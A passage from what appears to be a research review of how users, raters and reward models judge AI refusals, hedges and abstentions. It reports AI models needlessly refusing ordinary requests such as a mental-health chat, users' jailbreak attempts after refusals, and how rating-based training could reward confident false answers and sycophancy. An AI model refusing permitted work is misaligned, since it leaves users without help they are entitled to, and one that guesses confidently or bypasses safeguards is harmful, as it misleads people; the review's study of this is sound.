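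Pasch found that policy refusals had a higher win rate when they were longer or closer in topic to the prompt. Pasch measured topic similarity by converting the prompt and the refusal to vectors and comparing them. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity was associated with a win rate 1.6 points higher for policy refusals and 2.5 points higher for technical refusals. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a 9-point gain for policy refusals, which more than doubled their usual win rate, but had no clear effect for technical refusals.

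Voters may have liked the reasons or alternatives that longer refusals are more likely to contain, or they may just have liked length, as raters often do. A standard deviation in length is a big change if Pasch calculated it across all responses, most of which are full answers. A developer who adds a sentence of explanation to "I can't help with that" should expect to gain much less than 9 points.

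Attempting the task helped far more than rewording the refusal, and voters don't seem to mind a warning very much if an answer follows it. Responses with ethical disclaimers won 38% of their comparisons, slightly more than ordinary responses did, but this was partly because they were often compared with outright refusals. Against ordinary responses they won 27%, while policy refusals won 4%.

### Styles of refusal

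Votes show which response a user preferred but not why. In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) asked people what they thought of different refusals. They ran two studies with roughly 105 participants, one on refusals caused by technical limits and the other on those caused by policy. Each study compared four styles of refusal: a brief denial with no reason, a factual one, one that diverted the user to something else, and an opinionated one. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the others. They generally liked the diverting style.

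*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapted these styles for a larger experiment and added partial compliance. In the experiment, 480 people in the United States each rated eight query-response pairs, giving 3,840 ratings. The queries were neutral, and each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For "How do vaccines work?", the benign motive was a medical student's assignment and the malicious one was a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are harmful.

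GPT-4o wrote five responses to each query in advance, four of them restrictive. A direct refusal gave no reason, an explanation-based refusal gave one, a redirection declined but offered related information, and partial compliance gave general information without actionable details. The fifth response, full compliance, answered the question. Every participant saw each restrictive style once and full compliance four times. For half of the participants, the chatbot answered the benign requests and gave restrictive responses to the malicious ones. For the other half, it did the reverse.

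Participants rated each response on several scales from 1 to 7. Adding the published effect of each style to the average for full compliance gives these estimates:

| Response | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
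| Explanation-based refusal | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 2.59 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Partial compliance reduced satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanations and redirections fell between the two, with nearly equal effects, so this experiment doesn't confirm the preference for diversion that Wester and colleagues found. A bare refusal was the worst option in both studies.

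Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to make partial-compliance responses seem cooperative while being deliberately vague, and not to say that anything was missing. Participants still rated these responses slightly more transparent than refusals that openly gave a reason. They may have rated how informative the response was, or failed to notice that details had been left out. Partial compliance might score lower with an open disclosure such as "I'll explain the general principle but leave out the details", but this experiment didn't test that.

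The queries also seemed harmless. Participants asked about vaccines, classic jokes, the benefits of a balanced diet and what to do about a wild animal in the suburbs. The ratings are good evidence of how people judge needless refusals, but people might react differently if they had asked for something dangerous.

### Does the user's motive matter?

Zheng and colleagues report that the user's motive explained about 0.04% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found a response, compared with 22% for the style of response. They conclude that developers should focus more on writing better refusals and less on detecting intent.

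The average effect of a malicious motive was only 0.07 points because two opposite effects nearly cancelled. The published coefficients imply that participants with a malicious motive rated the chatbot's response about 0.45 points more appropriate than those with a benign motive did when it held back, and about 0.3 points less appropriate when it complied fully. For direct refusals alone, the malicious motive raised the rating by about 1.1 points. Participants playing a wrongdoer could apparently see that the chatbot had some reason to refuse them.

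According to the paper, malicious users also reacted more negatively to refusals than benign users did. That claim rests on a regression with separate terms for motive, style, their combination, and whether the chatbot had treated the right users with caution. In this design, motive and style together determine whether the caution was appropriate, so the last term is redundant. The coefficients therefore can't be interpreted separately, although their sums can. The sums show that participants with a malicious motive were about 0.7 points more satisfied with direct refusals than participants with a benign motive, and about equally satisfied with partial compliance.

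The style of a refusal mattered much more than the user's motive, but participants were paid to imagine their motives. Someone who only imagines planning a fraud loses nothing when the chatbot refuses, so they may judge the refusal differently from someone who is really planning one.

### Reward models prefer different refusals

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the systems that guide training produce judgments that match these preferences. They had five reward models and GPT-4o judge the same five kinds of response, using their own queries and 440 more openly harmful ones from CASE-Bench, a safety benchmark. They presented each query without a motive, with a benign one and with a malicious one.

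Of the restrictive styles, participants liked partial compliance best, but the reward models often ranked it last. Several reward models ranked direct refusals first when the motive was malicious. On the harmful queries, two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore affect how readily the trained model refuses, even if the developer never decided on a refusal policy.

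The nine language models that the researchers tested seldom used partial compliance, as one would expect if reward models discourage it. But the researchers didn't train any models, so they can't show that reward models were the cause. The reward models' preference may also be defensible, because a vague answer is usually a bad one, and a clear refusal seems reasonable when a user has announced a plan to commit fraud.

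### What users do after a refusal

A user may dislike a refusal but keep writing. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured whether people stopped writing, using logs of real conversations with 15 models. The logs came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected on a public demonstration site in 2023, and WildChat, collected from a free chatbot running OpenAI's models.

People who send risky prompts tend to have short conversations even when the model answers, so simply comparing refused users with others would be misleading. Users refused by the chatbot Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely than others to write again, but the gap was only 3 points after Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked.

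The adjustment relies on the fact that language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In one log, ten conversations contained the same word-for-word request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another. GPT-4-Turbo refused nine times and complied once. If chance alone decided which users were refused, any later difference between the users is an effect of the refusal, much as in an experiment with random assignment.

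Exact duplicates are too scarce to carry the whole analysis, so Kireyev's main method uses every prompt with at least a slight sign of risk according to OpenAI's moderation tool. For each conversation it predicts two things from the prompt: e, the chance that the model would refuse, and m, the chance that the user would write again after an answer. With Y equal to 1 if the user did write again and 0 otherwise, the estimated effect is:

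[sum over refused conversations of (Y − m) − sum over answered conversations of (e / (1 − e)) × (Y − m)] / number of refused conversations

The first sum compares what refused users did with what they were predicted to do after an answer. The second corrects that prediction using people who did get an answer, with more weight on prompts that the model was likely to refuse. In one of the *Encanto* refusals, the predicted chance of staying after an answer (m) was 0.293 and the user left, which contributes −0.293. The user who got an answer also left, although m was 0.371. That prediction was too high, and because the predicted chance of refusal (e) was 0.497, the correction adds 0.367. Over all 36,410 conversations in that log, refusals lowered the share of refused users who stayed by an estimated 13.4 percentage points.

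Kireyev estimated the effect separately for each combination of model and log. Of 19 cases, 13 had enough data for a reasonably precise result:

| Model and log | Change in share of users who write again (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
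| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
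| Llama-13b base model (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (WildChat, risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Seven cases show a clear loss of about 3 to 17 points, and six show no clear effect. Among those six, the result for GPT-4.1-mini rules out a loss of 1 point or more, while the result for GPT-3.5-turbo is compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain.

The size of an effect also depends heavily on the method. When Kireyev compared only closely matched prompts, which is nearer to the natural experiment, the loss for the March 2023 GPT-4 rose from 17 points to 31, and the loss for the January 2024 GPT-4-Turbo fell from 10 to 4. The loss for Vicuna-13b fell from 7 to under 2 and was no longer clear. The predictions may also miss some feature of the prompt that affects both the model and the user, in which case refused users would differ from the rest by more than chance. According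 to Kireyev's sensitivity tests, four of the seven losses would remain even if a hidden factor tripled the odds of refusal.

Some refusals in this study cite a lack of ability rather than policy. Most are probably policy refusals, since Kireyev kept only prompts with some sign of risk, but the estimates don't separate the two kinds. The models that refuse most are also hard to study this way. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, which left too few similar answered prompts for comparison.

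Users who leave a conversation may still be using the service, since they can open a new chat and try the prompt again. Staying isn't a sign of satisfaction either, because when users wrote again after a refusal, 58% of their messages repeated or rephrased the request and 20% tried to get around the refusal with a jailbreak, such as asking the model to play a character without rules. Jailbreaks made up 6.5% of messages after answers. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model with a sizeable positive estimate, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model respond again, often with what it had just refused to write.

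Brief refusals again seemed worse than longer ones. With the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, shorter refusals lost 16.6 points and longer ones lost 9.6. This fits the ratings that Wester and colleagues collected and the votes that Pasch analysed.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) studied users' follow-up messages in the same two sources but found that refusals were no more common before negative feedback than before other messages. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, so most complaints must have been about something else. The two findings are compatible if many users leave without complaining when they are refused. A developer who looks only at written feedback could then underestimate how much people dislike refusals.

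Users can also go to another model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to estimate a discrete-choice model, a statistical model of how people choose between options. It covers whether users send a risky prompt and which language model they think responds best, given that it may refuse. They found that proprietary models gave better responses and had larger market shares but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. They estimate that the market could become more concentrated in favour of proprietary models if every developer had to follow the same moderation policy.

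If the estimated market shares are right, one developer's refusal may prevent little harm, because the user can take the request to a more permissive model. But Arena chooses the models at random and hides their names until after the vote, so the shares are predictions of what people would choose. Real customers are also influenced by price, habit and which chatbot their employer provides.

### Newer models and newer votes

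Much of this evidence concerns models from 2023 and 2024, and refusals have changed since then. Li and colleagues tested 16 models, many of them recent, on harmful requests. The models complied fully or partly 21% of the time. When they didn't comply, they usually said so, gave an ethical reason and offered or provided a safer alternative. They rarely showed sympathy or softened the refusal in other ways. Users may welcome the alternatives, but the ethical reasons could annoy them as much as the old stock phrases did.

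Refusals of legitimate questions have become rare in at least one sensitive area. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 refused any, with ten refusals and three respectively. Some of the refused conversations were about psychiatric medication. If models now refuse mainly when a request is dangerous, users may have fewer reasons to object than Pasch's voters did, although those who are refused could dislike it just as much.

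*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes a newer release of 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, collected from April to July 2025. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combines that release with one from the summer of 2024. Both papers use the votes to study other questions, but Pasch's classifier is public, so researchers could run it on the new data. Because the site lets users mark both responses as bad, researchers could also distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two refusals that users disliked. They would need to check the classifier first, since it was trained on older refusals with phrases like "as an AI language model".

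### Is the refused user a fair judge?

The main objection to all these measurements is that a policy refusal often exists to protect someone other than the user. A man who wants help tracking his former partner will prefer a chatbot that helps him, and his former partner doesn't get to rate the response. If he gives a refusal a low rating, that shows it hindered him, as it was meant to.

*EvalTree* (2025) examined Arena comparisons in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only one of the two responses as toxic. The unflagged response was often a refusal. Voters preferred the flagged response 51% of the time and the unflagged one 28%, and the rest were ties. A developer who trained a model on these votes without any other safeguard would be teaching it to produce toxic text on request.

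The objection is weaker for the 70% of policy refusals in Pasch's data that followed prompts the moderation tool did not flag. The tool misses some harmful requests, but refusing to help someone cheat in a video game doesn't clearly protect anyone. In cases like that, the user's annoyance is good evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

The same distinction matters for Kireyev's results, but the logs don't show whether a lost user was a novelist who was wrongly suspected or someone who gave up on a harmful plan. Kireyev warns against optimising for engagement alone, since the study measures how refusals affect engagement but not how much harm they prevent. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues considered both kinds of user, and they found refusals somewhat more appropriate when the user had a bad motive. But none of these studies asked the people whom a refusal might protect.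 The MultiPref annotators came closest to being neutral, since they had no stake in the requests, and they also often disagreed about refusals.

Some refusals are meant to protect the user, so the user's opinion of them should count for more. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with mental health professionals and people who had used chatbots for mental health support. Users said refusals felt especially invalidating when the chatbot misread their intentions. One had been chatting about how a single drink now left them tired, and the chatbot treated it as a request for medical advice. The users accepted that models have to guard against misuse, but wanted them to get better at telling misuse from ordinary use.

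## Do people prefer a wrong answer to an admission of ignorance?

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues report an experiment with 599 people, who were on average more satisfied with false answers than with non-answers, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than correct ones. Users still have more reason to welcome an abstention than a policy refusal, because an abstention protects them from a false answer, while a policy refusal often protects someone else.

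### Correct answers, false answers and non-answers

The researchers recruited US adults through Prolific in February 2026 and showed each person 18 questions, with an AI's response to each one. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and included whether to wash chicken before cooking it and what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct two-sentence answer to each question, then a false version that changed something important but stayed believable. For the question of whether US lawyers can lie for a client, the correct answer was no, and the false answer was that they may exaggerate details if it helps the case.

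The non-answer was "I'm unable to answer that question." A user can't tell from this whether the model lacks knowledge, ability or permission. Some participants also saw a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Only the versions with a reason are clearly abstentions.

Participants were split between five groups. One group saw no non-answers, two groups saw two among their 18 responses, and two groups saw four. Within each pair, one group got reasons and the other didn't. The remaining responses were half correct and half false in every group. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, was:

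| Non-answers among 18 responses | Correct answers | False answers | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

An average of 1.23 on a scale that starts at 1 means that participants gave the lowest rating to at least three in four of these bare non-answers.

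They also rated each answer's accuracy, giving correct answers about 3.9 and false ones about 3.1. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy, since people may value getting a definite response. But 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so participants were mostly unsure about the false answers. The experiment shows that people prefer a doubtful answer to none, but not that they prefer an answer they know to be wrong.

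Satisfaction also followed perceived accuracy closely. Participants rated false answers 0.82 points lower than correct ones on accuracy and 0.75 points lower on satisfaction. If that relationship held across the whole scale, an answer that seemed completely inaccurate would get about 1.1 for satisfaction, slightly less than a bare non-answer. This estimate is weak because it rests on two averages, but researchers could check it in the public data by looking only at the false answers that participants rated 1 for accuracy.

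Participants were also more satisfied when the AI seemed more confident. The correlation averaged 0.56 across all responses and 0.51 for false answers alone. This doesn't show that confidence caused the satisfaction, since people may attribute confidence to answers they already believe.

### Explanations, repetition and the need for closure

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare non-answers from 1.23 to 1.91. When non-answers were frequent, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may accept an explanation for an occasional failure but not for a repeated one. Alternatively, the explanations may have lost their effect through repetition, because participants in the frequent group saw each of the two stock reasons twice. Even the highest-rated non-answers scored more than a point below false answers.

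Participants disliked individual non-answers, but this barely affected their opinion of the system as a whole. At the end, they rated the system on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness, and on whether they would use it again. The system that always answered scored only 0.09 points higher than the others (95% interval −0.10 to 0.28). A developer who collects a rating after every response could therefore find that non-answers get much lower ratings, while a survey about the product shows little difference.

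Non-answers also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate. The researchers take this to mean that users don't automatically see caution as discernment. But in this experiment, half of the system's answers were false however often it declined, so participants would have been mistaken to trust those answers more. A better test would use a system that declines mainly when it would have been wrong, and would let people discover this.

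Some people want definite answers more than others do, a trait psychologists call the need for cognitive closure. Nahar and colleagues measured it with six statements, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain." People with a high need for closure didn't show a stronger preference for answers over non-answers. The gap in satisfaction between the two was 1.96 points for people one standard deviation below the average need for closure and 1.93 for those one standard deviation above it.

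But people with a high need for closure were worse at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. They also rated the system that always answered 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that sometimes declined, while people with a low need showed no clear preference. If a developer removed abstentions to please people with a high need for closure, those people would receive more false answers and be less able to spot them.

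When asked in general whether they would rather get some answer from an AI than none, participants averaged 3.03 out of 5, almost exactly neutral. They were far less tolerant of non-answers when they rated actual responses, so an attitude survey could badly underestimate the penalty for declining to answer.

### Using these ratings as a reward

Suppose a developer used these satisfaction ratings to reward a model. The group that saw two explained non-answers is the most favourable to abstention. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is:

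3.77p + 2.99(1 − p) = 2.99 + 0.78p

The model scores 1.91 for declining and 3.38 for answering when p, its probability of being right, is 0.5. It still scores 2.99 for answering when p = 0 and the answer is certain to be false. The model therefore does better by answering at every value of p, whereas a scoring rule with a large enough penalty for errors would make it decline when p is low.

Replacing a non-answer with a false answer also raises the rating more (1.08 points) than replacing a false answer with a correct one (0.78 points). If the non-answer gives no reason, the increases are 1.76 and 0.77 points. Training on such ratings would discourage non-answers more strongly than false answers.

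A model wouldn't raise its satisfaction ratings by detecting its false answers and abstaining instead. The system that gave nine correct and nine false answers had an average satisfaction of 3.38. If it replaced two of the false answers with explained abstentions, its average would fall to about 3.26, even though it would mislead people less often.

The effect on a trained model could be large. If the original model is equally likely to give a false answer or an explained non-answer, the reinforcement learning formula given earlier implies that the trained model would give the false answer 75% of the time with τ = 1. With τ = 0.1, it would decline only about once in 49,000 tries.

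Nahar and colleagues make a similar argument, using the example of a user who asks which city was Pennsylvania's capital in 1850. The user may suspect that the answer "State College" is wrong but still prefer it to an admission of uncertainty, and a model trained on that preference may learn to guess. The researchers didn't train a model, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

### Would real raters behave the same way?

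Every question in the experiment, such as whether to wash chicken, had a known answer, so participants could reasonably mark down a system that couldn't give it. They might be more forgiving if nobody knew the answer, or if it depended on information that only the user has.

Participants also lost nothing by believing a false answer. Someone who really was taking lithium would have much more reason to value "I don't know" over a false assurance that ibuprofen is safe. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about what users want when the answer affects them. But this matters less for the argument about training, because paid annotators don't suffer from the errors they reward either.

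Satisfaction is also different from helpfulness. A patient can be dissatisfied when a doctor admits not knowing what is wrong, yet still think the doctor was right to admit it. The question in the experiment was "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", an odd question for a response that contains no answer. Annotators who produce training data usually judge which response is better or more helpful, often with instructions about honesty, so they might rate an abstention more favorably.

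Each participant in the experiment saw only one response per question, so nobody chose between a false answer and a non-answer. The preference is inferred from average ratings. The gap between those ratings is large enough that the preference would probably remain if people saw both responses, but it could be stronger or weaker.

### Do people make better decisions when a model expresses doubt?

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used a game to measure how people act on an AI's expressions of doubt. A fictional AI called Marvin answered difficult questions about capital cities, and players decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Marvin was wrong half the time, so players who always relied on it, or always looked answers up, would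 finish with zero. To do better, they had to pay attention to Marvin's wording.

The researchers first showed 25 people only the opening words of Marvin's answers, such as "I think it's...", so that nobody could judge the answers. These participants relied on confident openings and plain ones such as "The answer is..." nearly 90% of the time each, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. A model whose answers contain no hedges will therefore seem confident even if they never express certainty.

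Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. For one group, Marvin sounded certain when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. These players made the correct choice 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. A player who relied on every confident answer and no hedged ones would have finished with 25 points.

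For the other two groups, Marvin's wording was misleading five times in the first 20 rounds, through either false confidence or unnecessary doubt. Only the false confidence did lasting harm in this game. When Marvin was confidently wrong, players chose correctly in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, although the wording had become reliable again. When it hedged correct answers, players chose correctly in 66% of the early rounds but 98% of the later ones.

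The 97% figure is probably too high for ordinary users. Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude spammers, which may also have removed honest players who misunderstood the hedges. The hedges perfectly indicated whether Marvin was right, so any other marker beside each wrong answer might have worked just as well. Players could look something up without losing time or points, unlike in real life. The researchers didn't ask players how much they liked the hedges, although they separately found that raters in several preference datasets tended to reject hedged text.

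### Less popular but more useful

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured people's decisions and their opinions of an AI search engine. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source, including a web search. Three of the four groups also saw answers from the search engine, which was fictional. Microsoft Copilot had generated the answers in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

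One group saw the answers with no expressions of doubt. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in impersonal language ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was wrong.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
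| Participants' final answers that were correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Desire to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges had no statistically significant effect on either measure. A developer who chose between the two based on willingness to use the system would pick the impersonal version, even though only the first-person version clearly improved accuracy.

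Random hedges probably helped because participants trusted the AI too much, and the hedges made them check its answers more often. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for an estimated 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A first-person hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it only from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right.

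Not all participants took a hedge as a reason to check the answer. A few thought the AI was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as a legal disclaimer may ignore it even when the doubt is real.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar conflict between impressions and decisions in an experiment with AI advice about moves on a game board. Hedged advice seemed 27.3 points less confident than advice in a comparison condition called "described". With hedging, people also accepted wrong moves 20.7 percentage points less often, though this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

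### How often must an answer be right to help?

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants without AI did better than those who saw the AI's unhedged answers, and took less time (1.57 minutes per question versus 2.13). The group without AI nearly always searched the internet themselves, while participants with the AI seldom did. If people would also search after an AI said "I don't know", the results for the group without AI roughly show what an abstention would achieve.

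When the AI was right, its answer raised participants' accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. When it was wrong, its answer lowered their accuracy from 64.7% to 33.0%, a loss of 31.7 points. If p is the probability that the AI is right, answering helps on average only when:

10.6p > 31.7(1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 75%. By the satisfaction ratings in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, answering was worthwhile even when p was 0%. The two experiments used different people and questions, but the gap between their results is large enough to show that satisfaction can be a poor measure of an answer's value.

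The 75% figure shouldn't become a general rule. It comes from eight questions, and the AI's right and wrong answers were to different questions. Participants could also search for good information elsewhere. Without that option, they would have done worse alone, and even a fairly unreliable answer might have helped. On the other hand, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, so it sets the threshold too low for questions where a wrong answer is dangerous.

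Current models are probably right far more than half the time on questions like these, so answering will usually be better. The threshold matters when the model has good reason to doubt its answer.

### When mistakes cost money

People might value an admission of ignorance more if they had to pay for errors. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the effect of wrong advice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and let participants say they didn't know. They chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

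When no money was at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it, so the AI must have led some people to miss questions they would have answered correctly on their own. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. People who are that confident in a false answer have little reason to rate it poorly.

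In some conditions participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In the third of these studies' experiments to vary AI access and payment, the AI's advice appeared automatically. In the one before it, participants could choose whether to ask, and a reminder of the payments appeared with every question:

| | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Average result over six questions |
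|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 27% | 41% | 32% | Loss of 3 cents |
| With AI | 16% | 8% | 76% | Loss of 36 cents |

The last two columns follow from the published rates and the payment rule. Access to a wrong answer cost much more than having no answer.

The payments did make people more careful. Those with access to the AI consulted it on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 when no money was at stake. Their share of "I don't know" responses rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people without the AI. Larger payments might have had a bigger effect. Feedback might matter more, because people can't learn from a penalty to distrust a false answer until they find out it was false.

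Marcoccia and colleagues compared having an AI with having none, so they can't show how people would have responded to an AI that declined. They also chose unusually difficult questions to make the AI fail. The result is good evidence about the harm of a wrong answer, but not about how often wrong answers occur.

### Explaining the policy in advance

People may respond better to abstentions if they know beforehand that a system will sometimes decline, and why. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest or which credit card to choose. One group was told that the AI would give advice only when it judged that its advice would help. On two of the middle four decisions, this group saw "No advice available." The other group received advice every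 time.

The researchers then measured how often, in the last two decisions, participants switched to the option the AI recommended. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance switched 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it hadn't. Among the rest, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference too small to be statistically clear.

This seems to conflict with Nahar and colleagues' finding that declining didn't make a system's other answers more credible. The advance explanation may account for the difference, since participants in the Nahar study saw reasons only within individual responses, if at all. Wolczynski and colleagues also measured whether people followed advice, not how accurate they thought it was. They suggest that self-rated experts found it tiring to keep comparing the AI's recommendations with their own judgment, and that an occasional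 abstention gave them a rest.

The 15-point difference may also have come from the advice given to the comparison group. On the two decisions where the AI gave the first group no advice, it recommended one good option to the comparison group, even to people who had already chosen an equally good one. Self-rated experts in that group may have become less receptive because the AI kept urging them to change good decisions. A third group that was not urged to change good decisions would show how much of the difference came from abstention.

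## Does preference data put a cost on admitting uncertainty?

In the preference data researchers have examined, hedged responses lose slightly more often than they win. The reward models they have tested penalise hedges much more heavily. This evidence is closer to real training than the satisfaction ratings Nahar and colleagues collected, because developers train on preference data like this. But nearly all of it concerns hedges, and no study seems to have counted how often raters choose an abstention over a wrong answer.

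### Hedges in four datasets

Zhou and colleagues looked for expressions of doubt and certainty in four datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a reward model. Two came from OpenAI, one comparing answers that a model wrote using web searches and the other comparing summaries. The third was Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" collection of conversations. The researchers describe all four datasets as human-annotated, but the fourth has "synthetic" in its title, so people may not have chosen its preferred responses.

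To detect the expressions, they used a list of text patterns, 105 for doubt and 76 for certainty. They had built the list by reading models' answers to multiple-choice questions, and they revised it until spot checks showed more than 90% accuracy. The last column below follows from the two published rates:

| Expression | Chosen texts that contain it | Rejected texts that contain it | Share of texts with it that were chosen |
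|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

Hedges appear at different rates in chosen and rejected responses, whereas the rates would be equal if expressing doubt had no effect on raters' choices. The difference is statistically significant but small, and reversing the choice in about one pair in 360 would remove it.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the kinds of text directly and found that raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty but do not favor expressions of certainty.

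The second part of that conclusion is well supported, since plain texts also beat texts that expressed certainty by 9%, but the same result makes the first part less secure. Texts that expressed doubt lost to plain texts by the same margin, so raters may have disliked any comment on confidence, or something else about the texts that contained one. Only the 8% disadvantage of doubtful texts against certain ones suggests that raters penalized doubt more than certainty. That result is slightly odd, because two kinds of text that lose to plain text by the same margin should be about even with each other. The three comparisons used different pairs, so the results don't contradict one another, but the texts probably differed in more than how confident they sounded.

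### How a small bias could grow

Even a small bias in the data could have a large effect on a trained model. The following calculation illustrates this but does not measure any real model.

Suppose a hedged response has a 47% chance of beating an equally good plain one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its reward is then lower by ln(5.02 / 4.47), or about 0.12. By the reinforcement learning formula given earlier, training then multiplies the odds of hedging by e^(−0.12/τ), where a smaller τ lets the model move further from its original behaviour. For a model that originally hedges 20% of its answers, the results are:

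| τ | Odds of hedging multiplied by | Share of answers hedged after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 2% |

With τ = 0.1, a preference that a rater would hardly notice cuts the odds of hedging to about a third.

The starting figure could be too low because some pairs have a hedge in both texts, which pulls the 47% towards 50% without showing anything about raters' preferences. If "9% less often" means that plain texts won 54.5% of direct comparisons and hedged texts 45.5%, the reward gap is 0.18, and τ = 0.1 cuts the odds to about a sixth.

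The calculation also assumes that raters penalize hedging equally on every question. If they penalize it on easy questions but prefer it on hard ones, a good reward model could learn the difference, and training would then teach the language model when to hedge. An average over four datasets can't rule this out.

Training doesn't always amplify a bias in the data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that Anthropic's preference data somewhat favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs. They generated up to 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest with the reward model behind Claude 2. This selection made the responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy increased. The data also favoured truthful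 responses, which may have outweighed the preference for agreement in the first test. Rewarding accuracy could likewise keep some hedges from being trained away, but only if the reward model scores justified doubt above unjustified doubt.

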